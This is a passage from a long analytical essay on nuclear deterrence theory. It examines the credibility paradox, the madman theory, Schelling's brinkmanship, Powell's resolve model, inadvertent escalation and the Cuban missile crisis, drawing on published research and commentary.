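The reassurance argument contains the same contradiction. An attacker is ruined only if the defender would retaliate, and the more rational the defender's leaders are, the less certain retaliation is. The argument therefore assumes that the attacker is rational and that the defender may not be. In a rivalry between two nuclear powers, each leader is both a potential attacker and a potential defender, so the argument has to assume both things about each of them.

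The paradox is much weaker for an all-out attack. A government whose country is in ruins has little to lose by firing back, so even a slight desire for revenge is enough to make it retaliate. The paradox is strongest when the country deciding whether to retaliate still has most of its cities, as it would after limited nuclear use or an attack on an ally.

### Doubt about the victim

The attacker cannot be sure that the victim will be sensible enough not to retaliate. With stakes this high, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter, so a slight doubt about the rationality of the victim's leaders is sufficient. They might retaliate out of fury or grief, or an officer might act alone.

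This is the most convincing way out of the paradox, but it changes how reassuring the argument can be. If the attacker's doubt is justified, some leaders would start a mutual slaughter against their own interests. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent. A deliberate small attack would then make no sense, but one that happened anyway, perhaps by mistake, would carry a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the doubt is not justified, peace depends on a bluff that a clever or reckless opponent might see through.

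Doubt about the victim's self-control also works less well against a desperate attacker, who would lose heavily by holding back. The attacker's self-control is equally doubtful, since the leaders on both sides are the same sort of people.

### Tying one's own hands

A government that would not choose to retaliate after an attack might still choose beforehand to make retaliation automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system during the Cold War, and War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, has published a proposal that the United States build one too.

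In theory, an automatic retaliation system solves the paradox completely, but the attacker has to know about the system and believe that nobody can switch it off. If the victim's leader can switch it off, the leader again has to decide whether to retaliate, and after a small attack a rational leader would switch the system off. If nobody can, a false alarm could destroy both countries.

Leaders can also commit themselves in a milder way, by staking their reputations on a threat. Some scholars worry about a "commitment trap", in which a president makes a vague nuclear threat, sees it fail, and then uses nuclear weapons to avoid the embarrassment of backing down. Rosendorf and his colleagues tested this in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited*, a survey experiment with 1,000 American citizens, and found no such trap. Respondents disapproved of a leader who backed down from an explicit threat, but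 not of one who backed down from an ambiguous threat, and using nuclear weapons brought more public backlash. A president who wants the public to force retaliation would therefore have to be very explicit, and even then the public might prefer that the promise be broken.

Thomas Schelling, the American economist and strategist, proposed a different kind of commitment, in which a state threatens to let events slip partly out of its control rather than to cause disaster deliberately.

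### Defenders who would rather fight

In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour tried to remove the contradiction instead of working around it. Their players are rational at every step, as Selten required, but can want different things. Some defenders prefer fighting to giving way, so carrying out the threat is rational for them. Zagare and Kilgour call such a threat credible. They call a threat capable if carrying it out would hurt the other side enough to make the status quo preferable.

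One of their games has three steps. A Challenger decides whether to demand something. If it does, the Defender concedes or resists. If the Defender resists, the Challenger backs down or holds firm, and holding firm means war. When both sides know each other's preferences, solving the game backwards gives these results:

| Who would rather fight than give way? | What would follow a demand | What happens |
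|---|---|---|
| Neither side | The Defender resists and the Challenger backs down | The Challenger makes no demand |
| Only the Challenger | The Defender concedes | The Challenger makes a demand and wins |
| Both sides | War | The Challenger makes no demand, unless it prefers war to the status quo |

The first row is surprising because the Defender is safe even though its own threat is not credible. It can resist because it knows that the Challenger will back down. Zagare concludes that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, and that theorists have paid too much attention to the defender's threats and too little to the challenger's.

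This is somewhat reassuring in a crisis that begins with demands, but less so in the air base example, where the attacker has already acted and the victim must decide whether to make things worse.

The paradox disappears when both sides would rather fight than give way, because the Defender would carry out its threat. This is easy to believe of a country resisting a conventional invasion, but in a nuclear war it means that the Defender prefers mutual destruction to conceding. A leader with that preference can be instrumentally rational, since retaliation serves the leader's aims, but few people would call those aims moderate. Perfect deterrence theory therefore keeps the premise that leaders are rational by giving up another premise of the reassurance argument, that a rational leader avoids ruinous actions.

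Zagare and Kilgour see no compelling reason to think that the high cost of war protects states any better today than it did just before the First World War, when the British writer Norman Angell made much the same argument.

Their theory does suggest a simpler reason for much of the peace, which is that many states are content with what they have. Zagare repeats a remark by the political scientist Robert Jervis that theories based on the balance of power and the cost of war cannot explain why the United States has not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. The obvious explanation is that it did not want to. Peace between contented states does not depend on whether a victim would retaliate. But it does depend on the states having moderate aims, and the objection from conflict gives us reason to doubt that they will once they are in a serious dispute.

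### Acting mad

If a slightly irrational leader makes more convincing threats, a rational leader has a reason to seem irrational. Machiavelli noticed in the sixteenth century that pretending to be mad can be wise. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young strategist, gave the first full account of this idea for the nuclear age in a March 1959 lecture in Boston called "The Political Uses of Madness". He later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, the American government's secret history of the Vietnam War.

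Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who threatens another state with war unless it meets his demands. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) explains that Ellsberg saw two kinds of madness that could make the threat believable. The blackmailer might be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he might be perfectly consistent but have strange aims, for example if he doesn't care about the cost of war or won't accept anything short of total victory. Ellsberg's example was Hitler. He thought Hitler had relied on seeming unpredictable when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on seeming to have abnormal aims when he demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938.

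Schelling made a similar argument in the 1960s. He observed that many features of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts, and that a fanatic or a mental patient who threatens suicide can make other people obey. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his own argument as a warning to Americans about how their adversaries might behave, not as advice.

Richard Nixon named this idea the "madman theory". According to a memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war. His aides were to spread the word that "We can't restrain him when he is angry", and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon expected the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

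In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces around the world, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over Alaska. He hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to settle, but he got no concessions. Sagan, who long debated Waltz, and the historian Jeremi Suri have argued that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did not understand the signal because the alert looked like an exercise or a defensive precaution. All Rise News, an American news site, quotes a simpler explanation, that the Russians did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war over Vietnam.

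Part of the difficulty was that Nixon kept the strategy secret. In Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* (2025), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz argues that Nixon hid it from Americans because he knew they would hate it. Nixon said privately in 1973 that the United States would never have a madman as president, because its system throws such people out.

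Donald Trump has been much more open about wanting to seem unpredictable. As a candidate in 2016, he complained that America was "totally predictable" (Seitz and Talmadge, *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, 2020). According to Responsible Statecraft, in 2017 he told his trade representative not to give South Korea thirty days to make concessions, but to tell the Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute".

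Commentators have also applied the madman theory to Trump's 2026 conflict with Iran, and reached opposite conclusions. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) says he may be a sane man feigning irrationality. The Cato Institute's *Trump's Madman Diplomacy Isn't Working on Iran* argues that frequent and outlandish threats lose their force. The two-week ceasefire of April 2026 seems to support Cato's argument more. According to All Rise News, it left Iran in control of the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump called Iran's ten-point plan a workable basis for negotiation even though Iran had demanded the same terms before his latest ultimatum.

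It is also unclear how much of Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats is performance. Voice of America, the American state broadcaster, publicized a count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, replied that not all of them deserved to be taken seriously.

Even hollow threats can influence voters, however. *Weapons of Mass Deterrence* (Wucherpfennig et al., 2026) reports a large German survey in which many people believed the Russian threats, and those who did were much less willing to send modern weapons to Ukraine. The researchers think the threats work by limiting what democratic governments can do. But people who already opposed sending weapons may have been readier to believe the threats, which would explain some of the link. The survey's experiment could not settle this because it had little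 effect on what people believed.

### Does seeming mad help?

A threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out against someone who complies. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if stopping will keep them safe. A madman can easily make others believe he will shoot, but they have less reason to believe he will hold back if they stop. This is Fearon's problem of agreements that nobody can enforce, and it is worse when nobody trusts the leader to want peace.

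McManus therefore argues that the effect depends on the kind of madness that opponents perceive. She separates leaders with extreme aims from leaders who do not weigh consequences at all, and madness about one issue from madness about everything. Her predictions, with the historical case she uses for each, are as follows:

| | Extreme aims, rationally pursued | Decisions made without weighing consequences |
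|---|---|---|
| Only on some issues or when provoked | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Possibly helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| In everything | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

An opponent can safely give in to a leader who is fanatical about a single province, because the leader will then be satisfied. Giving in to a leader who always wants more only postpones the fight, and perhaps makes the leader stronger when it comes. If a leader might attack at any time because of a change of mood, giving in offers very little protection.

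British prime minister Neville Chamberlain's dealings with Hitler are an example. Early in September 1938, Chamberlain complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus concludes that British officials thought Hitler rational but extreme, and gave way partly because they believed, or hoped, that he was extreme only about uniting Germans. They were wrong about the extent of his aims, so the case shows a reputation for limited madness helping a leader whose ambitions were unlimited. McManus does not claim that her four cases prove her theory, since other factors also affected each outcome.

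In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) ran a broader, statistical test, using news reports to score leaders' reputations for madness. She examined whether other states start fewer military disputes with leaders who seem mad, and whether targets respond with military action when such leaders start disputes. An error in her measure of military strength affected the main results, so she published new ones in a correction (McManus 2020).

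The corrected results on the first question go clearly against the madman theory. In 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of leaders in a given year, states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had even a slight reputation for madness, and the effect was much larger when the reputation was strong. Because leaders might gain such a reputation by getting into fights, McManus used reputations from the year before and allowed for each leader's recent disputes. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influenced this result most, but the result held when she left out the most extreme reputations.

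On the second question, the results from 759 disputes were more mixed. Targets were more likely to respond militarily to a leader with a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation for madness made a military response less likely, but only when the leader's state held less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military capabilities. McManus suggests that weaker states benefit because their opponents have less to fear from them later. If she is right, a slight reputation for madness would help North Korea more than the United States in a dispute between them.

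These results rest on few cases. Leaders with strong reputations for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, or about 2 per cent. Most of the disputes also had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and a reputation for madness might be worth more in nuclear disputes, where the credibility paradox is at its worst.

In the corrected results, leaders with a strong reputation for madness in newspapers were less likely than others to respond militarily when someone else started the dispute. This is the opposite of what their reputations suggest, though perhaps they held back because they faced stronger opponents.

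Schwartz (2023) is more favourable to the madman theory. In the five survey experiments reported in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but did significant political damage at home. Americans disapprove of a leader who seems mad, and foreign governments may then doubt that the leader has enough support to carry out the threat. Survey respondents are not governments in a crisis, so the experiments are better evidence about the damage at home, which depends on the opinion of ordinary citizens.

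The two lines of research have since moved closer together. McManus (2025), in a talk also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, accepts that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible, but argues that it also makes promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong. A reputation for slight madness may therefore help a leader in a particular confrontation, but a very strong one makes other states want to get rid of the leader.

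### Reading a leader who may be acting

Even a limited advantage from seeming mad gives stable leaders a reason to behave wildly, which makes wild behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of leaders are unstable and that they make wild nuclear threats in 80 per cent of their crises. If stable leaders do so in only 5 per cent of theirs, a wild threat raises the probability that a leader is unstable from 5 per cent to about 46 per cent. But if stable leaders have learned that acting mad works, and make such threats in 40 per cent of their crises, the probability rises only to about 10 per cent.

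Putin's and Trump's threats do not show whether either man is irrational or only acting, because an unstable leader and a rational one pretending to be unstable would both make them. Fair Observer's *Is Trump Just Pretending to Be Mad?* (2026) notes that we still do not know whether some past leaders were acting.

Calm behaviour is better evidence of stability, since only a few of the unstable leaders in this example behave calmly. But a calm leader's threat to retaliate is also the hardest to believe.

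Politics may also reward genuine irrationality. McManus describes a model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff in which preferences evolve over generations. People who reject poor offers even when fighting would be worse can do well, because others learn to offer them more. If something similar happens on the way to high office, success is weaker evidence of good judgement than the reassurance argument assumes. A leader may have reached the top by being unreasonably stubborn with rivals who gave way, and may later face a rival who won't give way.

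The reassurance argument requires only that leaders be rational, but anyone who takes comfort from it must also be able to tell that they are. A leader deciding whether an opponent's threat is a bluff must be able to judge the opponent's rationality too. Opponents know that madness can be an act, so a sane leader who pretends to be mad has to take a real risk to be believed, such as putting nuclear forces on alert during a war. This can cause an accident or provoke a frightened response even if the leader is sane.

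## Can rational leaders end up in a nuclear war?

Rational leaders can end up in a nuclear war that none of them wants, because a war can start without anyone choosing it. A government that would never give up its cities for a province may still accept a small chance of losing them. It may also believe that its rival is about to strike, or it may bomb a target without understanding how much the target matters to the other side.

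### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes convincing, because the boat may now tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. Similarly, a government that could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still send troops towards a disputed city or begin a small war, either of which makes a nuclear war a little more likely.

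This is brinkmanship, which Schelling defines as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that the government creating it does not completely control. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where anyone standing on it may slip, and rejects the usual picture of a cliff edge where a leader decides whether to jump. Brinkmanship requires this lack of control because a rational opponent would expect a leader who kept the final decision to decide against war, as in the air base example.

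The risk of war also has to be small enough for the threatening side to bear while the opponent decides. Schelling's example is a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver could not use speed as a threat. A moderate risk is also safer if a government misjudges its opponent. If the government threatens certain war and the enemy cannot stop in time, the government must fight or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, the odds are nineteen to one that it will avoid war.

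Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning a dispute is worth 100 to a leader, yielding is worth 0 and a nuclear war would cost 10,000. The leader can take a risky step, such as stopping the rival's ships, and the rival yields to such a step half the time. If the step carries a probability *r* of nuclear war, its expected value is

(1 − *r*) × ½ × 100 − *r* × 10,000

This is positive when *r* is below about 0.5 per cent, so a rational leader will take a step with a 0.4 per cent risk and refuse one with a 0.6 per cent risk.

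If the rival does not yield, the leader faces the same choice again. The earlier risk has passed, so if the odds have not changed, the next step is as attractive as the last. Twenty steps at 0.5 per cent each carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A rational leader would refuse that risk as a single gamble, because the expected loss would be about 950 for a prize of 100.

A single crisis is unlikely to last twenty steps. If the rival yields half the time, a crisis lasts about two steps on average and carries a risk of about 1 per cent, so 9.5 per cent is closer to the risk of ten crises. A rational leader also learns from refusals. A rival who has refused six times probably does not yield half the time, and if the chance of yielding falls to one in ten, the leader should accept a risk of only about 0.1 per cent. Rational leaders therefore tend to stop early, but they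 still take the first steps and may do so again in the next crisis.

Getting through one crisis should not encourage leaders much. Schelling compares a government that creates a crisis and escapes war to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette and learns very little about how dangerous the game is.

A sceptic can object that however tense a crisis becomes, somebody must still decide to launch the missiles. Schelling answers that governments make decisions imperfectly even when their leaders are cool-headed. A decision may depend on who is in the room or which studies the staff have finished. Leaders delegate some decisions to people who would choose differently, and they act on ambiguous warnings. This answer is plausible but general, and the theory of brinkmanship does not itself explain how a war would begin. Powell (2003) acknowledges in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation,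 and National Missile Defense* that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could escape control in this way, but credits later research on accidents and command systems with filling much of the gap.

### A contest of resolve

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a formal model. He defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of nuclear attack that it would run if it were sure to win by running it. Let *w* be the value of winning, *s* the cost of submitting and *d* the cost of disaster. Running a risk *r* is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and submitting is worth −*s*. The first is at least as good as the second as long as *r* is no greater than

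*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

With the numbers used above, resolve is 100 / 10,100, or about 1 per cent. If submitting would leave the leader 1,000 worse off, resolve rises to about 11 per cent. Leaders make submitting worse for themselves when they make public promises, send troops and lose soldiers, so a rational leader may accept risks late in a crisis that would have looked absurd at the start.

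A crisis then works like an unusual auction in which the bids are risks of war. Suppose one state will hold on until the cumulative risk reaches 3 per cent and the other until it reaches 2 per cent. If war has not already broken out, the second state backs down at 2 per cent and the first wins. But both states have run the same 2 per cent risk.

If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute state gives way at the start, because it would only run a risk and still lose. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. As the crisis goes on, each learns that the other is more resolute than it expected, until one decides that the risk is too high.

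In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of about 1.5 per cent. It stops well short of its 10 per cent limit because holding on longer does not guarantee victory. The figure depends on assumptions Powell chose for illustration, but the model shows that the risk can be above zero even when both leaders calculate perfectly. Powell objects to using the name "rational deterrence theory" for Waltz's claim that major war between nuclear powers is nearly impossible, because a theory of rational deterrence should also explain why deterrence sometimes fails.

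Powell finds that an American missile defence, unless it were extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States. The American government would have less to lose from a disaster and so would press harder in a crisis, even if it did not overrate its defences.

No state in the model enjoys taking risks. Powell thinks critics often miss this when they treat cautious behaviour in real crises as evidence against brinkmanship. A state can hate every risk it takes and still prefer it to submitting. McDermott stresses that real leaders also differ in their tolerance of risk and in their self-control. These differences make it harder for an opponent to know when a leader will stop taking risks.

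### Striking for fear of a strike

A person who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar may shoot, even if both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. Each may fear that the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational governments could end up at war for the same reason.

In the example he used, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

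| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 0 instead of −0.5. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both sides wait and one where both attack, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, attacking is better when the probability that the other side will attack is above one half.

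Schelling then supposed that each side might attack when it should not, because its leaders are irrational or somebody makes a mistake, and that both sides know how likely this is. He expected each side's fear of attack to increase the other's, and was surprised to find that it did not. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of making such an attack, both still wait. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other must attack first, and the side with the 80 per cent chance, knowing this, attacks too.

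A leader in a grave crisis may conclude from the crisis itself that the opponent is unreasonable. If both leaders think this way and their doubts are strong enough, each has a reason to strike, even though both are in fact reasonable and would prefer peace.

How strong the doubt must be depends on what a first strike would achieve. Suppose a leader rates the harm from peace at 0, from being struck first at 10,000, and from striking first at 9,000 because the enemy would retaliate. With these invented numbers, the leader should strike only if the probability of an enemy attack is above 90 per cent. If the enemy's forces are so vulnerable that the harm from striking first is only 1,000, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Secure second-strike forces therefore make this kind of war much less likely, as Waltz would have expected.

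Even a large advantage in striking first does not have to cause a war. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that are completely stable despite such an advantage, and concluded that strategists had focused on it too narrowly. Schelling's table also leaves out the option of backing down, which most frightened leaders have.

The advantage of striking first may even discourage leaders from starting wars. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Leaders who know that a border war could end in a first strike have a strong reason to avoid it. This supports the reassurance argument before fighting starts, but the same incentive makes a war more dangerous if one breaks out anyway.

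Schelling described how warning systems can make rational fears feed on each other. A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and demands less evidence too. Each adjustment is sensible, but together they leave both sides less safe. In one version of his model, where the two sides are equally dangerous and have identical warning systems, both would do best to agree to have no warning systems.

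A warning system made this kind of mistake on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, quotes him as saying "They were lucky it was me on shift that night", and thinks that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting an attack. That seems too strong, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and ground radars would have shown no missiles arriving. But they would have had only minutes to decide, with a false satellite reading indicating that the war had already begun.

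### When conventional attacks hit nuclear forces

Inadvertent escalation begins with deliberate acts whose effect on the other side the attacker did not foresee, and it can happen without a false alarm. An air force will bomb enemy radars and command posts to protect its pilots, and a navy will hunt enemy submarines to protect its ships. But some of those radars may also warn of nuclear attack, some of the command posts may pass on nuclear orders, and some of the submarines may carry nuclear missiles. The defenders could therefore see their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons disappearing while the attackers think they are winning a conventional war.

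The defenders may conclude that they must use their nuclear weapons soon or lose them. They may also believe that the attacks are preparing the way for a first strike, since a first strike might begin this way. Bunn warns that precise conventional weapons sometimes share forces and communications with nuclear ones, so attacks in a conventional war could look like a nuclear threat.

Governments keep the locations of their nuclear forces secret, partly so that enemies cannot destroy them, but this also makes the forces easier to attack by accident in a conventional war. A perfectly informed leader would avoid hitting them, but a leader who is unsure where they are might lose the war by avoiding every doubtful target.

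Commanders therefore face a trade-off between military power and nuclear risk. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added this trade-off to his model and found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can effectively pressure a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a conventional option that can succeed without causing more escalation than the state wants. This is sensible advice, but the attacker has to know the opponent's limits, and inadvertent escalation happens when the attacker misjudges them.

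The length of a war also affects the risk that it turns nuclear. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a war that might turn nuclear at any moment through an accident, a local commander's decision or an attack on command systems. Evenly matched armies fight longer, so their wars carry more risk. With invented inputs, including a 1 per cent risk of nuclear escalation each month, Schram's formula gives a war between equals an average length of 4.8 months and a 4.8 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts about 1.8 months on average and the risk is about 1.8 per cent.

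A rational leader may therefore try to reduce the nuclear risk by attacking harder. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively, when earlier theories would have predicted restraint. In his model, nuclear weapons make wars rarer but may make the wars that do happen more aggressive.

Schram concludes that the risk of unintended escalation, more than the threat of a deliberate all-out attack, keeps nuclear powers from fighting each other. If he is right, the risk must be real, because leaders who recognized it as an illusion would have less reason to avoid conventional war.

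### Gambling on a few weapons

A rational leader who is losing a war might deliberately use nuclear weapons on a limited scale, hoping to frighten the enemy into stopping. Bunn notes that leaders might believe limited use could save them from a devastating defeat and also deter the other side from responding. He reports that in 2022 American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never reached Crimea, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right.

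The credibility paradox makes this gamble more tempting, because the more rational the opponent seems, the less likely it is to answer a small strike with all-out war.

A leader's personal interests can make the gamble look even better. Suppose that defeat would be a loss of 1,000 for the country and all-out nuclear war a loss of 10,000. The leader expects enemies at home to kill him if the country is defeated, so either outcome would be a loss of 1,000 for him. Limited nuclear use has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the enemy and an 80 per cent chance of leading to all-out war. It therefore raises the country's expected loss from 1,000 to 8,000 but reduces the leader's from 1,000 to 800.

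Such a leader is instrumentally rational, even though the gamble is terrible for nearly everyone else. Most leaders presumably care about their families or their country, and many defeated rulers survive in exile. Officers might also refuse the order, as Waltz expected. But caring only about personal survival, which usually makes deterrence work, is enough to motivate the gamble once defeat also threatens the leader's life. The leader does not need strange beliefs or a wish to die.

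Limited use also requires better judgement than threatening all-out war, which, as Weiner points out, leaves a wide margin for error. With a limited strike, the attacker has to guess how much damage will make the opponent stop and how much will make it retaliate. Schelling thought a single explosion might be unlikely to lead to general war, but that nobody quite knew what would happen, and there is still no experience to go on.

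### Which crises are most dangerous?

These dangers do not arise equally in every crisis. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, sort crises by how strongly the situation encourages either side to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation:

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak incentives for first use** | Stability-instability: leaders can fight small conflicts with little fear of nuclear war | Brinkmanship: the main danger is that events slip out of control |
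| **Strong incentives for first use** | Staircase: leaders may climb deliberately to nuclear use | Firestorm: leaders may choose nuclear use or stumble into it |

The incentives to strike first are strongest when one side's nuclear forces are much weaker, because the weaker side fears losing its weapons to a first strike and the stronger side may hope to destroy them. Some states also openly plan to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war. Two leaders could escalate to nuclear war through a series of deliberate decisions, even if both remain in control.

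The classification helps explain why both optimists and pessimists can find cases that support their views. A crisis in which both sides had secure forces and firm control over them provides little evidence about one in which a small arsenal might be destroyed on the first day.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-known test of these ideas is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had secretly sent Cuba nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, which seemed likely after the Bay of Pigs. He also wanted to make up for the large American lead in long-range missiles, and he resented the American missiles across the Black Sea in Turkey.

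President John F. Kennedy wanted the Soviet missiles out of Cuba without a war. He had publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put them there, and he feared that accepting them would weaken him at home and encourage Khrushchev to move against West Berlin. Both men had something to lose by yielding, and neither knew how far the other would go. Powell's model predicts a crisis under these conditions.

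An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Several of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike, but he chose a naval blockade, which put pressure on Khrushchev and left him time to retreat. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw the missiles from Turkey.

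But both leaders were missing important information, and some of the most dangerous events happened without their approval, which weakens the case for relying on rational leadership.

On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had agreed that the United States would bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

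Also on 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted, the air was stifling and the submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, before Vasily Arkhipov and others calmed him down. Other Soviet veterans doubt that he came so close to firing. Even if they are right, a few men under attack had a nuclear weapon and could not ask Moscow whether war had begun.

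The Soviet forces in Cuba also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. American officers were planning an invasion without knowing the warheads were there. Moscow had told its commander not to use them without permission, but it is far from certain that he and his officers would have obeyed while American troops were overrunning them. Weiner notes that Kennedy and his advisers made their threats without understanding that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already operational. An American leader could have weighed the known risks carefully, ordered the invasion, and started a nuclear war.

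### Restraint or luck?

Historians disagree about why the crisis ended peacefully. Some credit the leaders' restraint. Sheldon Stern, who studied the secret recordings of the White House meetings, writes that Kennedy repeatedly resisted advice to attack. Khrushchev also grew more cautious as the danger rose. When Castro urged him to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, Khrushchev was alarmed and moved quickly to settle.

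Martin Sherwin, in his history of the crisis, gives much more weight to luck, especially aboard B-59. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas takes a similar view of the nuclear age in general. Weiner, drawing on Pelopidas, argues that people look back at near-disasters and assume the system was bound to fail safely, when the outcome may have been a coincidence.

The two explanations, restraint and luck, are compatible. Kennedy's restraint kept the loss of Anderson's plane from becoming an air war. It did not directly stop the captain of B-59 from firing, although the captain might have been in a much worse position if Kennedy had chosen to bomb Cuba. Restraint reduced the number of dangerous incidents and the chance that each would escalate, but luck was still necessary in the incidents that did occur.

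The record also supports Schelling's account of brinkmanship better than the idea that both leaders recoiled from danger. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that senior American officials believed nuclear war could come without anyone coldly deciding to start it. They accepted some of this risk and deliberately manipulated it to influence the Soviet Union. According to Bunn, Kennedy himself guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three.

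### The reply from rational retreat

Defenders of the reassurance argument can answer that Kennedy and Khrushchev backed down because they were rational. They saw the danger, and each gave up something he wanted in order to escape it. Two fanatics in their position might have gone to war on 27 October. This is true of the two leaders, and it is evidence against the view that leaders in a grave crisis must be incapable of compromise.

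But it explains only the second half of their behaviour. Khrushchev had created the danger by sending the missiles, and Kennedy by threatening force to remove them. In the brinkmanship model, a rational leader raises the risk of war while it seems worth running and retreats when it becomes too high. Retreating does not cancel the risk already run. If a crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of war before one side yields, about one such crisis in fifty will end in war, even if the leaders in all fifty are equally sensible.

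Leaders also need time and information to back down. Kennedy and Khrushchev had almost two weeks, although their messages sometimes took hours to arrive. They could not have negotiated in the few minutes a missile warning allows, or called off an attack by a submarine they could not reach.

But leaders can learn from a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, and they avoided another confrontation as dangerous as Cuba for many years. Powell cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued that the crises over Berlin and Cuba taught the two sides how far they could push each other. In the model, crises become rarer when each side knows the other's resolve better. The calmer decades that followed are therefore good evidence about rivals who have already learned these limits. Powell warns that they may be a poor guide to a crisis between two new nuclear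 states, such as India and Pakistan, which may still have to test each other's limits to learn them.

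## What do the wars of nuclear-armed states show?

States with nuclear weapons have still fought wars, but no war since 1945 has turned nuclear. Non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear ones, and nuclear powers have fought each other along disputed borders. The reassurance argument is only that such wars will stay non-nuclear, and so far they have. How reassuring this is depends on why each war did not escalate further and whether any leader came close to a defeat that would have made nuclear use tempting.

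### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

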